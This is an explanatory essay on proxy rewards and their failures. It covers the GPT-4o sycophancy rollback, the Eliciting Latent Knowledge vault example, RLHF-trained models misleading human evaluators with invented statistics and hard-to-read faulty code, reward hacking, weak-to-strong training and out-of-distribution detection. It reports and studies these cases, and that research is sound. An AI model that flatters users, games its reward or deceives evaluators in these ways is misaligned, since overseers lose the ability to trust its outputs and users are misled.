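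A limit works as a stopping rule only if the developer knows roughly where to set it. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold model. Aouad and colleagues' rule of letting K grow with ln(pM) shows how the limit should change with more data, but not what it should be, because p is unknown. A limit that suits best-of-n sampling also won't suit reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence to reach the same gold reward.

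A limit on KL divergence can also block a harmless change while allowing a harmful one, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a chatbot's starting policy gives dangerous drug advice in one answer in 100,000, and training raises that to one in 100. The divergence is only about 0.06 nats. In the earlier warfarin example, the harmless-looking shift from 50% breezy answers to 90% had a divergence of 0.368 nats, so a limit of 0.1 would block the change in tone and permit the dangerous advice.

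For heavy-tailed errors, capping the reward is a more direct remedy than capping the divergence, because no response can then receive an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that this has a drawback where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Capped rewards would penalise a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run that covers a distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total is

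k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is βd ln k more than a single round would give. The new labels reduce the loss that β describes but leave α unchanged, so they don't remove the noise. The formula can't hold for unlimited k, and the researchers hadn't tested its assumptions. Other methods penalise scores on which several reward models disagree.

I think a KL limit is worth having, mainly because it takes little compute and slows optimisation. But staying within the limit is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

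### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

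OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that post rather thin, but welcomed the second explanation, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

According to the second post, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The update also included changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also judged that the user ratings probably made matters worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

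Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault, because it too measured whether people liked the model's answers. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will probably also like a flattering model in a short trial. The testers' unease was a different kind of evidence, though it was not quantified.

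OpenAI's account fits the pattern of overoptimisation, but it isn't a measurement like Gao and colleagues'. The company published no curve of true quality against training, and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI believes the signal contributed, but the release changed several things at once. It is also unknown how far the model had moved in KL divergence. It may not have been far, since a model trained on human conversation can already flatter people and only has to do so more often.

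If OpenAI's account is right, a more accurate reward model wouldn't have solved the problem. A thumbs-up records what a user liked at that moment, so a reward model that predicted thumbs-ups perfectly would still have scored flattery higher whenever users preferred it.

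## When the human labels are themselves wrong

Users who give flattery a thumbs-up make a consistent mistake. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, as they did for Goldberg's clinicians, but a proxy learns the consistent ones. Repeating them then raises its score on a held-out test, because the held-out labels contain the same mistakes.

Suppose doctors label 1,000 answers about painkillers, and 50 of the answers contain a true warning about paracetamol that the doctors all dismiss as needless. A proxy that gets the pharmacology right would match only 950 of the labels, while one that copies the doctors would match all 1,000, so the builders would reject the proxy that is right.

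If doctors' labels are wrong, more labels from the same doctors won't help. But a large model may already have the right information from its other training, and its builders could try to extract that information instead of the doctors' opinion.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by operating locks and machines in sequences too complicated for people to follow. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that rate highly.

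Some of those actions may result in the diamond being stolen while the camera still shows it. People would rate such a video highly. But the predictor could only forecast the false picture by accounting for whatever produced it, so its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of information latent knowledge.

To extract what the predictor knows, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter by labelling easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two very different reporters would fit those labels.

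The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds where the diamond is and reports which of these descriptions fits.

The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone. It does not use the rest of what the predictor has calculated, and it need not aim to please people.

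| Situation | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations occur in the training data, so both reporters score perfectly on it. If the labels contain mistakes, however, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a trick fools them in 20. The human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator is marked down for 20 correct answers.

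A vault system that searches for actions with a reassuring report would then have the same problem as before, because the human simulator answers "yes" whether the system protects the diamond or fakes the video.

### Letting the trickster write the labels

One remedy is to collect labels from somebody who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people watching the video, and then labels the case. If the operator has hidden a theft, the label is "no" even though every observer would say "yes", so a reporter that simulates an observer now gets the case wrong.

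Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. The direct translator reports the theft, which matches the label.

Their counterexample is a more thorough human simulator. It checks the video and actions for all 100 weaknesses, as a person with unlimited patience might, so it also matches the operator's label. It can miss an operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also fails. The new labels therefore no longer favour the direct translator.

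The two reporters give different answers again when the vault system finds a trick that no person could have thought of, such as corrupting the camera's memory through a transistor effect that depends on physics people don't understand. The thorough simulator checks its 100 weaknesses and reports that the diamond is safe, but the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

Builders could go further and use AI assistants to teach the operator new science, but Christiano and colleagues argue that there could still be tricks that depend on facts the operator doesn't understand. A network may learn to predict something with far less computation than it would take to learn to explain it. For instance, a future model might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computation needed by one that could also explain why.

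### What the worst-case argument assumes

The argument doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer them. They reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They do this because a method that works for today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another.

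The counterexamples also rely on more specific assumptions:

- The predictor represents important facts that people can't understand, even with help. Otherwise an operator could produce labels that expose the human simulator.
- A solution may use only slightly more computation than training the vault system without it. With an unlimited budget, people might study the predictor until they understood everything in it.
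- Training could plausibly find the bad reporter. This is easiest to believe if simulating a person is simpler than translating the predictor's calculations.

That last assumption matters a great deal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The centre, which published the original report, received 197 proposed solutions and awarded $274,000. One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers vary without tracking the diamond. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this reporter is still simpler than the translator even with the random choice added.

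Another proposal penalised sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and in each new attempt the screen goes up twice as fast, until it rises entirely between two frames. Each theft is almost the same as the last, so the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" once a human could no longer see the screen go up. However, it is hard to define a small change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but may reverse what the state means, in which case the direct translator's answer should also change abruptly.

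The predictor in these examples reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of facts joined by their probabilistic dependencies. Real neural networks are messier. Christiano and colleagues argue that a method should at least work in this simple case, and that messiness probably makes honest reporting harder. But it could also make it harder to learn to simulate a person faithfully, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

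### Models with wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give wrong answers while still representing the right ones. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and labelled each set twice, once correctly and once using a mistaken rule. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the mistaken rule when it contained "Bob".

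Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers "yes" if it is east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each set of questions, which produced 96 quirky models.

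They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where the model answers correctly. As with the two reporters, this leaves an ambiguity, because a probe could learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions in Bob's contexts, where the truth and the model's answer differ.

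Probes reading the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. The researchers measured this by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions, and one trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on hers. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The share of the gap recovered is

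(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% when calculated from the unrounded scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the share was 89%.

Some probes in later layers matched Bob's answers instead of the truth, although they had done just as well on Alice's questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing, a rule that requires no labels from Bob's contexts.

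Results also varied by subject, with the best method recovering 92% of the gap on hemispheres but only 40% on a set of science questions. Probes trained without labels to find a pattern that reverses when a statement is negated did worse. One such method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything.

A separate detector checked for unusual internal activity, using only Alice's easy questions as the baseline. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.95.

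These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the vault problem. Bob's rules give wrong answers even to easy questions, so a probe that had learned one of them would have failed in training. The human simulator is dangerous because it is right on every easy question and goes wrong only on hard ones. The models had also been trained to answer hard questions correctly for Alice, which favoured representing the truth in an accessible form. A predictor trained only on video might not represent it in a form that a probe could read as easily.

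### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Training a policy against a proxy for human approval may make human judges' mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and two tasks whose correct answers the researchers knew. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

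Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten programming students. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

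| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' judgements ended up less accurate than chance. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on questions before and after the model was trained and spending slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

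On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the evaluator caught the earlier model's faulty program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

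The programming reward was a fairly good proxy for the evaluators. It had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between true correctness and their verdicts was only 0.49. A developer who judged this proxy by its agreement with people would have had little reason to reject it. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

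They also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. This doesn't contradict Mallen and colleagues' results, because the probe was trained on questions such as whether the assistant was helpful, not on correct and incorrect programs. The probe may also have failed because the model didn't represent which of its programs were wrong.

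### A later check of the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The training program cut each story so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. Neither reward model received any of the story, so both could score only how good an argument sounded. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In reruns with the original set-up, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

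Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full story.

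They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. The fault was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. In a version of the check posted on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the fault explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues reply that many developers cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since a judge who can't check the facts has to go by how an argument sounds. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which then couldn't earn more reward by being honest. The human measurements still show that the trained models' wrong answers fooled more people, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect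 when a model could earn the same reward by being right.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider feedback from users more worrying than feedback from paid labellers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on user feedback can favour manipulating the users who are vulnerable to it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that approval and misleading language both rose after RLHF. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the model's responses, but in a marketplace test the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

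### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Researchers can't easily study people supervising a model that knows more than they do, because nobody would have the correct answers to check it against. Weak-to-strong training replaces the people with a small model.

1. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. The teacher labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
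3. The researchers train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. They test both against the correct labels, along with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, which shows what the student might have achieved.

A classifier can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. If the labellers are wrong about a random fifth of a group of similar examples, the classifier does best in training by giving the correct label a probability of 80%, so the label it rates most likely is correct every time. But if the labellers are always wrong about answers that quote an invented statistic, their labels train the classifier to make the same mistake. Only what it learned earlier from other data can counteract this.

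Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 did much better than its teacher on standard language tasks. When they also rewarded the student for being confident, even where it disagreed with the teacher, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old, but both versions of the method remain common baselines.

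The usual measure is the share of the gap that the student closes between the teacher and the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student closes 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. This ratio becomes meaningless when the gap is tiny. In one later experiment, the teacher scored 71.05%, the model trained on correct labels 71.31% and the student 73.80%, so the student recovered more than 1,000% of the gap.

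### Students on an unfamiliar dataset

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, which tested whether a student's improvement survives a change of dataset. They trained reward models with two pairs of language models: a Llama teacher of one billion parameters with a Llama student of eight billion, and a Qwen teacher of 1.7 billion with a Qwen student of eight billion.

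Three of their datasets concern helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The researchers trained the teacher on half of one dataset's labels, had it relabel the other half for the student, and then tested the teacher and student on all three datasets in the group. They treated each dataset's own labels as correct, although UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

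Besides ordinary weak-to-strong training, they tested a remedy called anchoring. The idea is that a pretrained model already contains features useful for judging responses in general, and that training on one dataset may overwrite them with features peculiar to that dataset. Anchoring therefore keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = disagreement with teacher + λ × average squared change in the final layer's activity

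The average covers the words of the responses but not the prompt. The table shows accuracy in six of the tests.

| Model pair and training data | Tested on | Teacher | Ordinary student | Anchored student | Large model, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
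| Llama, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1% | 62.7% | 66.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% |

The ordinary Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 does fairly well on that dataset, but it is barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. A student's improvement over its teacher is also hard to predict. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points over its teacher on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

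Still, the paper's title makes the failure sound more general than its figures show. Ordinary students were more accurate than their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. Their accuracy was low mostly because every model did badly when it was trained on a different dataset from the one used to test it. On Anthropic Helpful, a large Llama model trained directly on that dataset's labels scored 72.6%, about 18 points above the ordinary student trained on HelpSteer3. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored about 12 points below that 72.6%.

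Across all the tests, changing the dataset lowered scores by 5.22 points even with the original labels. Learning from a weak teacher lowered them by another 1.15 points for ordinary students, but only 0.23 for anchored ones. Anchoring therefore removed most of the small loss due to the teacher but left the larger loss due to the change of dataset.

Le and colleagues report that anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. Those comparisons overlap, because 24 measure the student's gain on another dataset and 24 more measure the same gain minus any loss on the original dataset, which is often the same number. The other 12 measure the student's gain on its own dataset. In a small practical test, where each reward model chose the best of four responses, anchoring raised accuracy by 2.22 points over ordinary training.

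In the last row of the table, the anchored Qwen student improved slightly on its teacher on HelpSteer3 but fell 2.6 points below it on Anthropic Helpful. Trying other penalty strengths and other layers didn't fix this. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the teacher, which suggests that the two datasets reward different things. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in how people labelled them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

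### How far a small model errs like a person

Weak-to-strong experiments are informative about human supervision only if small models make mistakes somewhat as people do. Both do worse on harder examples, and both can make consistent errors that more labels won't correct. But Le and colleagues compare their small teacher models only with the datasets' labels, so their results don't show whether the teachers make mistakes on the same examples as a person would.

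Burns and colleagues warned in 2023 that people's errors might be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors. A language model learns from large amounts of human writing, including people's misconceptions and the arguments that persuade them. Its training data probably contains much less that would help it predict the mistakes peculiar to one small model. The strong model might therefore disregard the errors in a small model's labels but reproduce those in a person's, as the human simulator does.

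Unlike a small teacher, people can also limit their labels to cases they are sure of, look things up or ask a colleague. Mallen and colleagues' easy questions represent the first option.

The simple tests that Wen and colleagues used in place of programmers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Most weak-to-strong experiments offer weaker evidence that their stand-in resembles human evaluators, but this result covers only one task, and the researchers designed the tests after watching how their evaluators worked. Evaluators also made many more mistakes once the policy had trained against those tests. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labelled responses that already existed, and no policy had learned to write responses that the teacher would mislabel.

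## How to tell that a proxy is out of its depth

People use a proxy when they don't have the right answers, so they can seldom see directly when it goes wrong. They have to rely on warning signs, most of which help them detect either that an input is unlike the training examples or that the proxy's output for it is wrong. Researchers call the first problem out-of-distribution detection, and people often use detectors built for it to judge whether the output is wrong.

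A proxy can be right about an unfamiliar input. For example, a spam filter trained on English email might correctly flag a lottery scam in Portuguese because the message contains a link that appears in hundreds of the training examples. A proxy can also be wrong about a familiar input. If doctors have marked down 50 answers for including a true warning about paracetamol, a proxy trained on their labels will mark down the next answer that includes it, with high confidence.

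Suppose a proxy judges 10,000 answers, 500 of them unlike its training data. It misjudges 20% of those 500 (100 errors) and 5% of the other 9,500 (475 errors). A detector that flagged exactly the 500 unfamiliar answers would catch only 100 of the 575 errors, or 17%, and 400 of the answers it flagged would be ones the proxy had judged correctly.

### The proxy's own confidence

Low confidence is the easiest warning sign to check, since most classifiers already output a probability. But a classifier can be most confident about the inputs least like its training data. A logistic classifier computes a weighted sum of features, z, and assigns its first category the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The boundary between the two categories is at z = 0, and the magnitude of z grows in proportion to the distance from it, so an input far enough from the boundary gets a probability near 0 or 1 even if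 it is unlike anything in the training data.

Take a crude spam filter in which z is the number of exclamation marks minus 3.

| Exclamation marks | z | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 40 | 37 | 100%, less about 1 in 12 quadrillion |

If no training email had more than six exclamation marks, the last two rows are extrapolation, yet they contain the filter's most confident predictions. The email with 40 might be a friend's annotated chess games, in which an exclamation mark means a good move. The filter gives an email in Finnish with no exclamation marks a 95% probability of not being spam, because nothing in the formula distinguishes it from an ordinary English email.

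Neural network classifiers usually end with a similar calculation, applied to features the network has learned. A Bradley–Terry reward model uses the same formula, with z as the difference between two responses' scores, so a response that scores far too high also gets a probability near 1 of being the better one. In LeVine and colleagues' test, confidence did not fall to match accuracy when the summaries were in French.

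Some detectors use the size of a classifier's raw outputs, which the usual conversion to probabilities discards. Outputs of 2 and 0 give 88% confidence, and so do outputs of 12 and 10. An energy score, ln(exp(first) + exp(second)), is 2.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second. The detector treats inputs with low scores as unfamiliar. This doesn't help with the chess email. If its outputs are 37 and 0, its score is 37, which would make it look more familiar than any real training email.

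### Distance from the training examples

A distance detector compares a new input with the training examples, without using the classifier's verdict. The builders run each training example through the network and record its internal representation, the list of numbers in one of the later layers. They do the same for each new input, and the detector flags it if it is too far from its nearest neighbours among the training examples. If the builders set the distance threshold so that 5% of held-out examples exceed it, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar inputs.

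In the spam example, the chess email is 34 exclamation marks away from the nearest training email, so a distance detector flags it. The Finnish email has no exclamation marks, which puts it at distance zero from every training email that also has none, so the detector misses it. A neural network has a much richer representation, but it may also discard differences that didn't help to predict the training labels, and a new input may be unusual in just those ways.

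A small distance from the training data is also poor evidence that a verdict is right. "Avoid ibuprofen while taking warfarin" and "Take ibuprofen while avoiding warfarin" share nearly all their words, so a network might represent them similarly. If the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, as when the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the distances don't change.

### When detection can be learned

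These detectors learn only from familiar examples but have to recognise kinds of input they have never seen. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when that is possible. Their classifier has several known categories and one extra verdict, "none of these". An unfamiliar input belongs to none of the known categories, so giving it an ordinary label is always an error. This treats whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the classifier gets it wrong as the same question, which is reasonable for an animal classifier shown a lorry but not for a reward model, which may score an unfamiliar response correctly.

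Under one definition, detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable if a single method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available classifier. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a given collection, whatever the proportion of unfamiliar ones.

Except in trivial cases, no method can succeed if the collection includes every possible combination. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, if 10% of familiar emails and 50% of unfamiliar ones are very short, a detector that can use only length can't reliably tell them apart.

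- If 1% of incoming emails are unfamiliar, short familiar emails make up 9.9% of the total and short unfamiliar ones 0.5%. The best rule accepts short emails.
- If half are unfamiliar, the figures are 5% and 25%. The best rule flags short emails.

The training set contains no unfamiliar emails, so it looks the same in both cases, and no method can learn from it which rule to use.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of candidate classifiers that are limited in a technical sense that normally makes ordinary classification learnable. The proof assumes that some candidate accepts infinitely many inputs and that every input is flagged by at least one candidate. A finite sample leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar inputs may lie in them. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable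 only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are astronomically many of them. With a single known category, the candidates must also include almost every way of dividing up the inputs, so meeting the condition is of little practical help.

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when they are always far from familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones are always more than 0.2 away from that range. Once every familiar number is within 0.2 of a training example, a detector that flags any input more than 0.2 from all the training examples makes no mistakes. Fang and colleagues state a general version of this result for nearest-neighbour detectors, on the conditions that the space of inputs is bounded and closed and the familiar categories are learnable. Telling photographs of objects from handwritten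 digits is a task of this kind, but telling photographs of ten kinds of object from photographs of a hundred other kinds is much harder, and the familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap.

The impossibility results apply to detectors that must handle every kind of unfamiliar input in a collection without training on examples of them. They don't rule out a detector built for one specified shift, such as a known change of camera, or one trained on examples of that shift. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different settings need different methods.

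An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adds results for AUC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. AUC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but detection is still unlearnable over all distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem. A builder who doesn't know which problem they have may not know whether they have enough examples.

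### Disagreement among several models

Builders can also train an ensemble, a group of models for the same task, and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. In D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic example, an ensemble containing both pairs of parameters would show that the early case counts do not determine the size of the peak.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability mixes together. A reward model may give response A a 55% chance of being preferred because people are almost evenly split (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little about such responses (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. If every model in the ensemble gives 55%, the uncertainty is probably aleatoric. If half give 15% and half give 95%, the average is still 55%, but the disagreement shows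 that the uncertainty is epistemic.

However, disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its members share. Suppose five models are each wrong on about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, all five would give the same wrong answer on only one question in 100,000. But if a mistake they all learned from the same labels accounts for eight of those ten percentage points, they will all give the same wrong answer on at least 8% of questions. Disagreement could then reveal at most a fifth of each model's errors.

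Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of an ensemble of reward models that compare summaries. They started each member from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new, random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the human comparisons.

First they used disagreement within the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for the one on which the ensemble's predictions differed most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on 4,096 comparisons picked at random. A similar method had helped in about three-quarters of the games and simulated robot tasks that Paul Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017.

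Gleave and Irving checked whether the disagreement signal was at fault by replacing the human labellers with a reward model trained on the full dataset and drawing labels at random from its probabilities. This gave them the correct probability for every pair, so they could measure the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's overall probabilities were still well calibrated.

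Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, but they didn't pretrain several models to test this. They studied one task with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the correlation was still rising as the ensembles grew.

Later researchers used ensembles mainly to protect against overoptimisation. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help reduce it. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes how this partial success led to reward models that estimate their own uncertainty.

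### Internal signs of a flipped preference

A single reward model can also be inconsistent, reversing its ranking of two responses after someone rewords them without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reveals such reversals. The researchers took response pairs that four reward models had ranked correctly, drawn from a harmlessness dataset and a truthfulness test. They paraphrased the responses or added remarks about a response's quality, which shouldn't affect which response is better, and kept the altered pairs whose ranking flipped. For one deliberately poisoned model, they also used a trigger word planted during its training.

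Paraphrasing flipped 31% to 53% of the correct rankings on the harmlessness dataset, depending on the model. The researchers rewrote each pair up to 15 times, stopping if its ranking flipped, so ordinary rewording would probably flip far fewer.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list of numbers representing a model's internal activity into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Each feature tends to correspond to a more specific concept than one of the original numbers does. For each pair, the researchers averaged each of the 16,384 features over the words of each response and took the difference between the two responses. They then trained a small classifier on 70% of the pairs to tell flipped pairs from unaltered ones, and tested it on the other 30%. The table shows its accuracy for a reward model with eight billion parameters on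 the harmlessness dataset.

| Alteration | Original activity | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in training | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Paraphrases by Claude, absent from training | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added remarks, as in training | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Added remarks with new wording | 54.9% | 83.1% |

The classifier did little better than guessing on paraphrases when it used the original activity, but the sparse features made most flipped pairs easy to detect. Accuracy fell by 22 points when a different language model wrote the paraphrases, so some of the earlier accuracy probably came from recognising GPT-4o's style.

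The design can't fully separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of a wrong verdict, because every flipped pair was also reworded and the classifier had to distinguish it from an unaltered pair. A stricter test would include paraphrases that left the ranking correct. The researchers name entirely new families of alteration as a next step, so it is unknown how well the detector would work on a failure nobody has simulated.

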